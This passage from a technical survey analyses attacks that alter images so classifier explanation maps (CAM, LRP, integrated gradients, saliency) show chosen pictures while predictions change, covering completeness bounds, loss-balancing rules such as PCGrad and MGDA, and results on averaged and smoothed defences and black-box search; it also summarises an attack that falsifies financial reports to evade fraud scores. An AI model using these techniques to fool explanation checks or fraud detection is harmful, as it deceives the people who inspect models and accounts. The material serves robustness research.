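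$$\tfrac12\Big(\|m^{y}(x') - m^{y}(x)\|_1 + \|m^{y'}(x') - m^{y'}(x)\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the original image. If the model gives "dog" a score of 9 and "cat" a score of 3, the two maps must change by a combined total of at least 6. The attacker can confine all of that change to the cat map by raising the cat score above 9 and leaving the dog score alone. The bound then doesn't help a defender who checks only the dog map.

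Boopathy and colleagues tested this with attacks that changed the prediction while keeping the CAM maps as close as possible to the originals. They took the smallest budget at which an ordinary attack succeeded and increased it by 60 per cent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the larger budget was of little use against the two-class check. It changed the remaining difference between the maps by about 2 per cent when they measured both classes and 6 per cent when they measured only the original class.

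Boopathy and colleagues also compared the two sides of the inequality on small networks. For handwritten digits, the median change in the maps was 9.82 and the median lower bound was 8.11. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. They describe the bound as "quite tight".

Completeness connects the map and the prediction in the linearised system too. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) treats a complete method's map as linear near the image. Under that assumption, the label cannot switch to another class if the summed changes in the two classes' maps do not fully close the gap between their scores. The rows of $J$ for a complete method add up to the gradient of the output. In the toy model, the two integrated-gradients rows are both (1, 0.5) and add up to (2, 1), which is the gradient of $x_1x_2$ at (1, 2). A target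 map therefore fixes the output through its total. If that total matches the output the attacker wants, the prediction adds no further constraint, and if it doesn't, no input can satisfy both.

The direct bound does not apply to normalised maps, such as those Dombrowski and colleagues compared, because normalising removes the total. In the toy model, moving from (1, 2) to (2, 4) raises the output from 2 to 8 and changes integrated gradients from (1, 1) to (4, 4). The L1 change is 6, exactly the minimum the bound requires, but both normalised maps are (0.5, 0.5).

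The bound also does not apply when the two maps explain different classes. Many displays show the map for whichever class the model predicts. Before the attack, that might be a dog map with a total of 9, and afterwards it might be a cat map with the same total. The two maps could be identical without violating completeness. The bound can also fail if the defender uses a blurred copy of each image as the baseline, because the baseline output can then change with the image and no longer cancels. Gradient saliency and Guided Backpropagation are not complete, so the bound does not apply to them. It also does not apply to the version of LRP that starts with a relevance of 1, because that version's total is the same whatever the class score.

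Even where the bound holds, it may be too loose to prevent an attack. Zhang and colleagues note that an attack can succeed despite their own proposition if the map change that a defender would tolerate is much larger than the required change in output. They add that the attacker could use attacks that rely less on gradients. If the output is a probability, it can change by at most 1. Spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, a change of 1 is about 0.00002 per pixel, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the Pearson correlation with the original map at 1. Positive and negative scores can make the bound looser still. A map whose positive scores total 10.5 and whose negative scores total −9.5 sums to 1, but its absolute scores total 20, so a change of 1 is 5 per cent of that total.

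This is consistent with the tight results of Boopathy and colleagues, who explained class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Those scores can differ by much more than 1. A defender who wants a useful bound should explain these raw scores, keep the maps unnormalised and check the maps of both classes.

### Compatible and relaxed targets

Targets are certain to be feasible if they are the maps that all the methods give for one image within the budget, since that image is a solution. Such targets are of little use for deception, but they can test the search. The attacker picks a permitted image at random, records its maps, and then searches from the original image with those maps as targets. If the search doesn't reach them, the cause is a failure of optimisation rather than a contradiction between the targets.

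For other targets, the attacker can check the known links between methods before searching.

| Methods | Setting | Requirement for the unnormalised targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and $\epsilon$-LRP | ReLU network | Identical |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero | ReLU network without biases | Identical |
| $\epsilon$-LRP and DeepLIFT from zero | No biases, and non-linearities that give 0 at 0 | Identical |
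| Gradient saliency and gradient times input | Any network | At each input value, the scores' ratio is within $\epsilon$ of the original value, ignoring signs |
| Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values | Same baseline and class | Equal totals |
| CAM | Class score before conversion to a probability | Total equal to the class score, up to a fixed scale |

These checks can rule targets out but cannot show that the remaining ones are reachable. If a target fails a check, the attacker can replace the single map $m_k$ with a set $M_k$ of maps that would all serve the same purpose:

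$$\min_{x'}\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x'), c_t) + \sum_k \lambda_k \min_{m \in M_k} \|h_k(x') - m\|^2 .$$

The attacker can accept any positive multiple of a picture as a target. This removes the requirement on the map's total, which a defender who normalises the maps would not notice. The search then needs a lower limit on the scale or a loss on normalised maps, because otherwise it could lower the loss by shrinking a map towards zero without reproducing the picture. The attacker can also fix the scores in one region and leave the rest free. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels imposes 2,500 conditions per map, so it would take about 60 maps to match the 150,528 unknowns. Another option is to give linked methods a shared target and keep separate pictures for methods that work differently.

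Changing the picture may help more. Vadillo and colleagues suggest ambiguous explanations that could support both the true class and the wrong one. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the attacker could change the prediction to "cat" and have the maps highlight the cat. With a complete method, the cat map's total has to rise with the cat score, and this target puts the increase on the cat, where a viewer would expect it. They argue that ambiguity is the only way to mislead an expert who would recognise a plainly wrong prediction or explanation. They think suspicion is hardest to avoid when the true class, the predicted class and the class suggested by the explanation all differ.

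For an attacker with no particular wrong class in mind, they also suggest highlighting several regions or showing a uniform map. Highlighting several regions lets the methods differ, since one map can emphasise the dog's head and another its body. A uniform map is harder to produce for several methods at once. Gradient times input is uniform only if the gradient at each pixel is inversely proportional to the pixel's value, so gradient saliency can be uniform at the same time only if all the pixel values have the same magnitude.

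## Balancing the losses

Even if some image within the budget satisfies every target, the attacker still has to find it, and each step of the search can move the image in only one direction. If one term of the joint loss is far larger than the others, or if lowering one raises another, the attacker can reach one target and make no progress on the rest. To avoid this, the attacker can adjust the weights on the losses or combine their gradients using a rule that accounts for the conflict.

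### Losses on different scales

With equal weights, the explanation loss would have almost no influence on the search because it is so much smaller than the prediction loss. In a 224 by 224 map whose scores sum to one, an error of 0.00003 at a pixel is larger than the average score, but its square is only about $10^{-9}$. Rieger and Hansen's attacks lowered the mean squared error between a map and its target by roughly 1 to 3 billionths. The prediction loss $-\log f_{c_t}(x')$ is 0.7 when the model gives the attacker's class a probability of one half, and 6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand. Summing the squared errors instead of averaging them would raise the explanation loss only to about 0.00005.

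The simplest remedy is a fixed weight. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the map error by $10^{11}$ for ImageNet pictures, so an error of $10^{-9}$ counted as 100, and by $10^7$ for CIFAR-10 pictures. Most of this reduction follows from the size of the pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 49 times fewer pixels, so the average normalised score is 49 times larger and its square is 2,400 times larger. Their weight on the other term is harder to interpret because it was $10^6$ in the main experiments but 10 in a comparison of networks that included the same VGG-16. The appendix also describes it as a weight on the change in the image, whereas the published loss penalises the change in the output.

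The value of a loss is only a rough guide to its influence, because the search follows gradients. A large loss contributes nothing to the step if its gradient is flat, so a small loss with a steep gradient can dominate. An attacker who sets weights by hand should therefore compare the lengths of the gradients.

Even with weights on a common scale, an attacker must choose how much to favor each goal. In experiments on signals, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* kept the weight on the explanation at 1 and varied the weight on the prediction. With a larger prediction weight, the attack produced the chosen class more often but matched the target explanation less well. On the more complex of the two datasets, raising the prediction weight a hundredfold lowered one measure of the match, which runs from 0 to 1, by only about 0.01.

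### Two gradients that conflict

Take an input with two values and two losses whose gradients at the current input are

$$g_1 = (10, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-1, 2).$$

A small step $-\eta d$ changes loss $k$ by about $-\eta\, g_k \cdot d$. The dot product of the two gradients is $-10$, so a step that uses either gradient alone as $d$ raises the other loss. The sum of the gradients is $d = (9, 2)$, which gives $g_1 \cdot d = 90$ and $g_2 \cdot d = -9 + 4 = -5$. Loss 1 falls by about $90\eta$ and loss 2 rises by about $5\eta$, so the total falls by about $85\eta$.

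At this input, any fixed weight between 2 and 10 on loss 2 lowers both losses. But the gradients change with the image, which shifts the range of weights that work. Adaptive rules therefore recompute the weights at every step.

**Normalised gradients.** The attacker can divide each gradient by its length before adding them. This gives $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.45, 0.89)$, which sum to $(0.55, 0.89)$. Loss 1 falls by $5.5\eta$ and loss 2 by $1.2\eta$. GradNorm, a method for training networks on several tasks, has a similar aim. It rescales the gradients during training so that each task contributes a similar amount, according to *Personalizing Intervened Network for Long-tailed Sequential User Behavior Modeling* (2022).

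With two losses, normalising the gradients lowers both unless they point in exactly opposite directions. This is not guaranteed with three losses. If two methods both have the unit gradient $(1, 0)$ and a third has $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the sum is $(1.4, 0.8)$ and the third loss rises. Closely related methods, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, could outweigh Grad-CAM in this way. Normalising also scales a tiny, noisy gradient up to unit length, so a method that returns almost no useful information counts as much as the others.

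**Projection.** *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, also for training on several tasks. When two gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 .$$

In the example,

$$g_1' = (10, 0) + \tfrac{10}{5}(-1, 2) = (8, 4), \qquad g_2' = (-1, 2) + \tfrac{10}{100}(10, 0) = (0, 2).$$

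The projected gradients sum to $(8, 6)$, which lowers loss 1 by $80\eta$ and loss 2 by $4\eta$. The projection removes the conflict but does little to correct the difference in scale, since loss 1 still falls 20 times as fast as loss 2. If the attacker left the map errors at $10^{-9}$, PCGrad would stop them from rising, but they would barely fall.

PCGrad also needs a separate gradient for every loss. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) estimates that, with two tasks, this roughly doubles the gradient computation compared with picking one task at random at each step. Random switching was enough to reduce the conflict when training that video model, but it would not be enough in the two-gradient example, because equal numbers of steps along $g_1$ and $g_2$ average to $(4.5, 1)$, the same direction as the plain sum.

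**The minimum-norm combination.** The multi-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, apply it to attacks on classifiers. The weights solve

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\sum_k w_k\, g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

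For two gradients in conflict there is a formula for the first weight:

$$w_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{5 + 10}{125} = 0.12 .$$

The combination is $0.12\,(10, 0) + 0.88\,(-1, 2) = (0.32, 1.76)$, and its dot product with each gradient is 3.2, so both losses fall by $3.2\eta$. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step lowers every loss to first order, and the search stops.

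MGDA gives most of the weight to the shorter gradient, which is a problem for joint attacks. On a ReLU network, the loss for gradient saliency can have a gradient of zero even when the map is far from its target. MGDA would then put all the weight on that loss, get a combined gradient of zero and stop, although the other maps could still improve. Lowering both losses by equal amounts is also of little use when one is of order 1 and the other of order $10^{-9}$. Normalising the gradients first removes the difference in scale, and with two losses MGDA then moves in the same direction as the normalised sum.

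The table compares the rules over the same small distance, using the linear approximation. The last row shows the step that projected gradient descent usually takes.

| Rule | Direction | Change in loss 1 per unit of distance | Change in loss 2 per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (9, 2) | −9.76 | +0.54 |
| Normalised gradients | (0.55, 0.89) | −5.26 | −1.18 |
| PCGrad | (8, 6) | −8.00 | −0.40 |
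| MGDA | (0.32, 1.76) | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| Sign of any of these | (1, 1) | −7.07 | −0.71 |

### What the sign step changes

Under a maximum-norm budget, Bui and colleagues also keep only the signs of their combined gradients. All four directions in the example then become $(1, 1)$. Moving both values by $\alpha$ lowers loss 1 by $10\alpha$ and loss 2 by $(-1 + 2)\alpha = \alpha$. Taking signs removes the conflict in the plain sum, and the three balancing rules do not change the step.

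A weight affects a signed step only if it flips a sign. In the example, the attacker can raise the weight on loss 2 from 1 to just under 10 without changing the step. Above 10, the step becomes $(-1, 1)$, which lowers loss 2 by $3\alpha$ and raises loss 1 by $10\alpha$.

Taking the sign can also make a well-balanced direction raise one of the losses. If $g_2$ were $(-2, 1)$, MGDA would give about $(0.07, 0.83)$, which would lower both losses. The sign of that direction is again $(1, 1)$, but the signed step raises loss 2 by $\alpha$. An attacker can detect this by taking the dot product of the signed step with each gradient, or avoid it by stepping along the unsigned gradient and projecting back into the budget.

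### Min-max weighting and gating

PCGrad and MGDA use only the gradients, so they ignore how far each map still is from its target. Min-max weighting puts the weight on the largest loss and can reach compromises that no fixed weights would select. Suppose an attack on two methods has three candidate images, with errors of (0, 0.10), (0.10, 0) and (0.06, 0.06). For any weights that sum to one, the third image has a weighted error of 0.06, while the better of the other two has at most 0.05, so a weighted sum never selects the third image. The min-max rule selects it because its largest error is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the other two.

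In the two-gradient example, if loss 2 is the larger, a step against $g_2$ lowers it by $5\eta$ and raises loss 1 by $10\eta$. Loss 1 soon becomes the larger, the weight switches, and the search zigzags. When the two losses are exactly equal, the direction that lowers their maximum fastest is MGDA's $(0.32, 1.76)$. A common way to soften the switching is to set

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(e_k/\mu)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\mu)} .$$

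A small $\mu$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst method, and a large one makes the weights nearly equal. The attacker should first divide each error by its tolerance $\tau_k$.

Gating switches a goal off once the image satisfies it. The floor that Ning and colleagues placed under their classifier loss is a simple gate. Gating suits an attacker who needs every map to pass an inspection and gains nothing from making any map better than necessary. But if loss 1 is within its tolerance and the attacker ignores it, a step against $g_2$ raises loss 1 by $10\eta$, so it soon exceeds the tolerance and the gate switches it back on. Projecting $g_2$ to $(0, 2)$ avoids this because the step then leaves loss 1 unchanged to first order, while still lowering loss 2 by $4\eta$.

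Bui and colleagues soften the gate in their method, TA-MOO. They add a penalty to the MGDA problem, with strength $\lambda$, for any weight on goals already met. Of $m$ goals, let $s$ be met. Because the weights sum to one, their penalty simplifies to

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{k\ \text{met}} w_k^2 + \frac{1}{m - s}\Big(\sum_{k\ \text{met}} w_k\Big)^2 .$$

In the example, with loss 1 met, this changes the weight on loss 1 from 0.12 to $15/(125 + 2\lambda)$. Neither loss rises up to $\lambda = 20$. Beyond that, loss 1 rises in exchange for a faster drop in loss 2.

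### How the rules perform in attacks

Bui and colleagues tested these rules by trying to fool four different networks with one changed image. All four had been adversarially trained, which makes them harder to fool. The attacks used CIFAR-10 images, 100 signed steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the results with cross-entropy as the loss.

| Rule | Images that fooled all four networks | Average success per network |
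|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21% | 48.34% |
| PCGrad | 28.25% | 48.28% |
| MGDA | 25.16% | 44.76% |
| Min-max | 35.75% | 51.56% |
| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 51.10% |

The two rules that respond to unmet goals did best. TA-MOO fooled all four networks at once more often than min-max did, although its average success rate was slightly lower. Fooling all four matters more than the average if a single failure gives the attacker away.

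MGDA did worse than equal weights because EfficientNet had much shorter gradients than the other three networks. Its average gradient length was 0.98, while theirs were between 4.3 and 7.4. MGDA gave EfficientNet more than half the weight and fooled it 56 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for GoogLeNet. When the researchers replaced the four networks with four copies of ResNet-18, whose gradients were more similar in length, MGDA beat equal weights by 32.5 to 28.2 per cent. Explanation methods differ at least as much as these networks do, so MGDA without rescaling is a poor choice for a joint attack.

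PCGrad made almost no difference. The gradients may have conflicted too rarely for the projection to matter, or the sign step may have erased the correction. PCGrad helped much more in *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on models that control robots. These models build up an action over a series of denoising steps, and the attacker tries to disrupt several steps with one patch in the camera image. PCGrad raised the success rate from 92 to 100 per cent with three targeted steps, from 77 to 100 per cent with five, and from 14.9 to 30.9 per cent with ten. Most attacks on ten steps still failed, which *DRIFT* attributes largely to gradients that cancel one another. It acknowledges that projection cannot fully remove severe conflicts.

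Min-max weighting can perform poorly when some goals are unreachable. Bui and colleagues also tested universal perturbations on groups of images. In groups of four, min-max fooled the model on 50 per cent of images on average, compared with 38 per cent for equal weights. In groups of 20, the figures were 15 per cent for min-max and 24 per cent for equal weights. Hardly any perturbation worked on every image in its group, so min-max probably put most of the weight on images it could not fool. One unreachable target map could draw most of the weight in a joint attack in the same way.

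A high loss also does not mean the same thing for every network. Bui and colleagues found no clear relation between the cross-entropy loss on a network and how often the attack fooled it. Explanation methods have the same problem, because the same squared error can be obvious in a smooth CAM map and invisible in a grainy gradient map.

### Two attacks with several objectives

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, study a company that falsifies its annual accounts to raise its reported earnings per share and lower its M-score, a widely used indicator of accounting fraud. These goals conflict because changes that raise earnings tend to raise the M-score too. The two quantities can also differ in scale by a factor of 1,000.

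The attack first compresses each change $\Delta$ since the start of the search to $\mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\log(|\Delta| + 1)$. A change of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a change of 1 becomes 0.69. It then weights the goals with the exponential formula above, so the goal that has improved least gets the most weight. If one goal had improved by 1,000 and the other by 1, the second would get 99.8 per cent of the weight.

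Raff and colleagues tested the attack on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud, allowing relative changes of 5 to 40 per cent in the accounting entries. It achieved both goals in 49 to 66 per cent of the reports. Projected gradient descent on the average of the two objectives achieved both in only 2 to 4 per cent, less than the 9 to 13 per cent from attacking earnings alone. Changing the weights in steps of 10 per cent either raised both scores or lowered both. Normalising, rescaling and clipping the gradients did not help. With a second fraud score as a third objective, the attack achieved all three goals in up to 63 per cent of reports.

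Success in these tests required only that each score move in the right direction, by any amount. A map has to come close to its target, which is stricter. The compression would also not help with unscaled map errors, because $\log(1 + 10^{-9})$ is almost exactly $10^{-9}$. The comparisons do not test the compression and the weighting separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, search with a set of perturbations instead of one. Their aim is to make a classifier err, and they use eight different loss functions $f_i$ that all measure progress towards that aim. With $K$ perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$, the attack maximises

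$$-\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inner sum approximates the best value any perturbation in the set achieves on loss $i$, and the outer sum approximates the worst of these eight values. Each loss therefore needs only one perturbation that does well on it.

On 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models, the attack with five perturbations succeeded about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than a strong attack using cross-entropy alone. Its results were within 0.2 points of those from eight separate attacks, one for each loss. With only one perturbation, the attack came within 0.8 points of an estimated upper limit on the CIFAR-10 models. The losses conflicted little, and about 61 per cent of the main perturbations on CIFAR-10 and 58 per cent on ImageNet did well on all eight at once.

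These results provide little evidence about conflicting goals. A set of perturbations is also less useful against several explanation methods, because a defender who runs every method on one image gets the CAM and LRP maps from the same perturbation. The attacker therefore needs a single perturbation that works against all the methods ($K = 1$), which turns the objective into a smoothed version of min-max weighting.

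### Balancing several explanation methods

Neither of these attacks targets explanation methods, and no published attack appears to use PCGrad, MGDA, min-max weighting or gating to balance the losses of several such methods. The time-series attack comes closest, but it balances a prediction against one explanation with fixed weights. Rieger and Hansen attacked the average of three methods through a single loss on the mean map. The gradient of that loss is

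$$\frac{2}{K}\sum_k J_k^\top(\bar h - m),$$

so every method receives the same error signal, and the maps that respond most strongly to changes in the image dominate the step. This is acceptable if only the mean has to match. An attacker who needs every map to match would have to balance them, and the results on classifiers suggest starting with rescaled losses and a rule that favours unmet goals.

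Balancing can find a better compromise, but it cannot make infeasible targets feasible. For the function $x_1x_2$, gradient times input is always twice integrated gradients, so the two maps cannot both equal $(2, 2)$. Minimising the plain sum of squared errors leaves an error of 0.32 for gradient times input and 1.28 for integrated gradients, while min-max weighting makes both 0.89. If the defender tolerates an error of 0.9 on each map, min-max weighting succeeds and the plain sum fails. If the tolerance is 0.5, the output must be at most 2.5 for gradient times input and at least 3 for integrated gradients, so a gated search would alternate between them indefinitely.

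## What attacks on several methods have achieved in experiments

Rieger and Hansen ran the closest published test of a joint attack. They defended a network by averaging three explanation methods, then attacked the average with full knowledge of the defence. The X-Ensemble paper also reports an attack that aimed one changed image at several methods' maps, but the image only had to keep the detectors from raising an alarm, and no map had to show a chosen picture. Other researchers have reported attacks that work on several methods, but where the details are clear, they built a separate image for each method.

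### Attacking the average of three methods

The defence was AGG-Mean, which in this experiment averaged the normalised maps from LRP, Guided Backpropagation and gradient saliency on VGG-16. The attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and their equal shares in the average, but could change only the image.

Rieger and Hansen attacked the average of the maps from three explanation methods. They changed each of 100 ImageNet pictures over 1,500 steps so that its averaged map would resemble that of a second picture, while its class scores and appearance stayed nearly the same. They also attacked each of the three methods alone, as well as integrated gradients, which was not part of the average.

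The first three score columns below show how closely the map resembles the target before and after the attack. A successful attack raises correlation and overlap and lowers squared error. The last column gives the mean squared difference between the original and changed pictures.

| Map under attack | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Change in squared error (billionths) | Change to the picture |
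|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | −3.25 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | −1.76 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.89 | 0.0013 |

The attack moved the averaged map less than any single map. Attacking each of the three methods alone raised correlation by 0.77 on average. Attacking their averaged map raised correlation by about 70 per cent as much, and overlap by about 55 per cent as much. The standard errors for these two measures are about 0.01, so the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain the gap. In the examples Rieger and Hansen print, the averaged map also keeps much of its original appearance. They conclude that "the explanation stays robust" even when the attacker knows everything about the defence.

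### Hiding the centre of the picture

Their second attack had the simpler goal of removing all the attribution from a square in the middle of the picture that covered a quarter of its area. It did not constrain the rest of the map. The table gives the share of the map's total score that fell inside the square.

| Map under attack | Share before | Share after | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 34% | 2.1% | 6% |
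| Guided Backpropagation | 41% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 1.5% | 4% |
| LRP | 37% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Average of three methods | 37% | 5.1% | 14% |

Rieger and Hansen point out that the average kept far more of the original explanation than any single method did, but acknowledge that it was not completely robust. The attack still removed 86 per cent of the centre's score. The attacked average put only 5 per cent of its score in the square, compared with 25 per cent for a map that spread its score evenly. A user would probably conclude that the middle of the picture had hardly mattered, as the attacker wanted.

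This result is also the best evidence from these experiments that one image can mislead several methods at once. The averaged map's share in the central square, 5.1 per cent over all the pictures, is the mean of the three methods' shares. If no score is negative, each method's mean share there was at most three times that, or about 15 per cent. The methods started at 34 to 41 per cent, so one change to each picture at least halved the mean share in all three maps. Rieger and Hansen don't report the three shares separately, and the actual reductions may have been larger.

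The joint attack had the same goal for all three methods, and moving the score anywhere outside the square was enough to meet it. The result therefore does not show that an attacker could have produced a particular picture in each map.

### What the lower scores prove

The first attack is better evidence for the defence, but several features of the test could make the average look stronger than it is.

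On squared error, the average does only slightly better than gradient saliency, at −0.89 compared with −0.92. This small difference is weak evidence either way. Rieger and Hansen found informally that squared error did not match the visible changes well. How much an attack can reduce the error also depends on how far the map was from its target at the start. Averaging can bring the maps of different pictures closer together, which leaves the attack less error to remove.

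The gains in correlation and overlap have a similar problem because they exclude the starting similarity, which Rieger and Hansen don't report. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.82 is possible only if the starting correlation was 0.18 or less. Averaged maps may start out more similar, because averaging cancels some of the noise peculiar to each method and keeps what the methods share, such as a tendency to highlight the middle of many photographs.

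If the averaged maps of two unrelated pictures have a correlation 0.20 higher than their saliency maps do, the attacked average ended up just as close to its target as the attacked saliency map did. The averaged maps in the printed examples still look like the originals, which is evidence against this, but the examples can't show whether the same is true for all 100 pictures. Reporting the final similarity to the target alongside the gain would have been more informative.

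The attack on the average changed the pictures least, with a mean squared difference of 0.0013. The attack on gradient saliency produced twice that difference, and the attack on Guided Backpropagation more than eight times as much. Rieger and Hansen take the small change as further support for their defence, because they think averaging removes weaknesses an attacker could exploit. But the change could equally be small because the attacker didn't alter the pictures as much as they could have. Rieger and Hansen saw no visible difference in any of the changed pictures, so the attack on the average could probably have changed them much more without anyone noticing.

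A larger change to the pictures might not have closed the gap. The attack on LRP changed them less than half as much as the attack on integrated gradients did and gained almost the same correlation (0.81 compared with 0.82). The scores therefore don't show how well the attack on the average would have done with the same perturbation budget as the others.

A weak search could also have produced a small change and a modest gain. Rieger and Hansen took most of their settings from Dombrowski and colleagues, who had chosen them for single methods, and do not report restarts, loss curves or longer runs for the average. The second picture produces exactly the target averaged map, so the target was possible, but reaching it from the first picture may have required a visible change. The published results are not enough to tell whether this was the case or the optimisation failed.

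### The maps inside the average

A gain of 0.54 in the averaged map could mean that all three maps behind it moved about halfway to their targets, or that two moved most of the way and the third hardly moved. If the maps start out unrelated to their targets and to one another, and all have the same contrast, then steering one map perfectly and leaving the other two unrelated to their targets would give the average a correlation of one third with its target. Steering two perfectly would give a correlation of two thirds.

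A defender who displays the maps side by side needs to know which of these happened, because in the first case every map looks partly wrong, while in the second the third map contradicts the other two. Rieger and Hansen report only the average, though they could have checked this with the images they already had by comparing each method's map with the same method's map of the second picture. They also did not give each method its own target, so their experiment does not test the every-method criterion.

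The choice of three closely related methods also limits the result. A more varied average that included Grad-CAM might be harder to attack because the methods would respond to different changes in the image. It might instead be easier to attack if one method were so easy to manipulate that it could pull the average towards the target.

The attacked average also differed from those that performed well as explanations. To test how well each map found the important parts of a picture, Rieger and Hansen removed the regions it scored highest and measured how quickly the network's output fell. An average of gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM matched or beat each individual method on all five networks. In a separate comparison with regions that people had marked as important, SmoothGrad with Grad-CAM was the best combination on two of the three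 networks. The attack experiment included neither method in its average, so it remains unknown whether the most accurate averages also resist manipulation.

They did not attack AGG-Var, their aggregate that penalises disagreement, and they note that its awkward loss also makes it harder to evaluate as a defence. An attacker could use a smoother approximation of the loss or a gradient-free search, so the awkward loss is only weak evidence that AGG-Var is safe.

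### Attacking a plain map and its smoothed version

Rieger and Hansen suspect that averaging different methods protects the explanation by smoothing it, though they did not measure this. When a small change to the image sharply changes one method's map, the others may change less, so the average changes more gradually. Smoothing alone did not stop the direct attack on SmoothGrad in the chest X-ray experiments.

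*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) tested another form of smoothing against an attacker who knew about it. The defence, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), adds random noise to copies of the image and computes a map for each. For each pixel, it calculates a confidence interval for the median score and averages only the scores inside it.

The interval is based on counting how many scores fall above the median. Each score is equally likely to fall above or below it, so this count follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a set of coin tosses. With ten copies, the probability that at most one score falls above the median is about 1 per cent, and the same is true for below. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score therefore contains the median about 98 per cent of the time. SmoothGrad would average all ten scores, including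 any extreme ones.

This works well against random noise. With 50 copies, it reduced the variation in gradient saliency maps on ResNet-50 to about a quarter. But an attacker chooses the change to the image, so stability under random noise doesn't guarantee stability under attack.

To attack MeTFA, Gan and colleagues added a loss for the smoothed map $h_M$ to an ordinary attack on the plain map $h$:

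$$\lambda_1\|f_c(x') - f_c(x)\| + \lambda_2\|x' - x\| + \lambda_3\|h(x') - m\| + \lambda_4\|h_M(x') - m\| .$$

The first two terms keep the predicted score and the image close to the originals. The last two pull both maps towards the same target $m$. Like a joint attack, this uses one image and two explanation losses, but both maps come from the same explanation method. Gan and colleagues ran the attack separately for CAM, LRP and MASK, on 100 ImageNet pictures. They assumed the attacker used the same MeTFA settings as the defender.

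The table gives the mean absolute difference between each map and its target, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the defence's benefit that the adaptive attack removed.

| Method | Plain map, ordinary attack | Smoothed map, ordinary attack | Smoothed map, adaptive attack | Benefit taken back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 | 58% |
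| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 7% |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 9% |

For CAM, most of the protection from MeTFA's smoothing disappeared once the attacker took the smoothing into account, which fits with how easy CAM is to differentiate. For LRP and MASK, the adaptive attack barely improved on the ordinary one. Gan and colleagues conclude that MeTFA weakens the attack even when the attacker knows about it, and for all three methods the smoothed map stayed further from the target than an undefended map.

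The MASK results provide little evidence either way. Even without the defence, the attack left the MASK map at a distance of 0.145, and smoothing raised that only to 0.167. The two LRP figures for the smoothed map are almost the same, which could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. Gan and colleagues used the default settings of earlier researchers' attacks on plain maps and report no comparison of different weights $\lambda_4$ on the new term.

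The adaptive attack's third term also restricts the search unnecessarily if the defender displays only the smoothed map, because the attacker then doesn't need the plain map to match the target. Dropping that term might produce a stronger attack. If the defender displays both maps, the attacker needs both terms. But Gan and colleagues measured only how close the smoothed map came to the target after the adaptive attack, so their results don't show whether one image made both maps match it.

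The experiments didn't include LIME or RISE, which both sample altered copies of the image, because the underlying attacks need gradients of the explanation map. A black-box search doesn't need these gradients.

### Searching without gradients

Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can steer a map without access to the network's weights or gradients. Their attack, AttaXAI, needs only the class probabilities and the attribution map for each image that the attacker submits. It uses an evolution strategy, which makes random variations of a candidate, scores them and moves towards the better ones:

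1. Draw a set of $n$ images $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from a normal distribution centred on the current image $\hat x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Submit each image and record its class probabilities and map.
3. Compute a loss $L(z_k)$ for each image, made up of the map's distance from the target and the change in the class probabilities.
4. Estimate the gradient from these losses, and use it to move $\hat x$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Adjust $\sigma$ in a similar way.
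5. Repeat until the queries run out.

For a normal distribution, the estimate in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(z_k)\,\frac{z_k - \hat x}{\sigma^2} .$$

The estimate points towards the random variations in images with a high loss, so the search moves in the opposite direction. The search never differentiates the network or the explanation method, so it is less affected by the vanishing second derivatives that hinder white-box attacks on gradient saliency.

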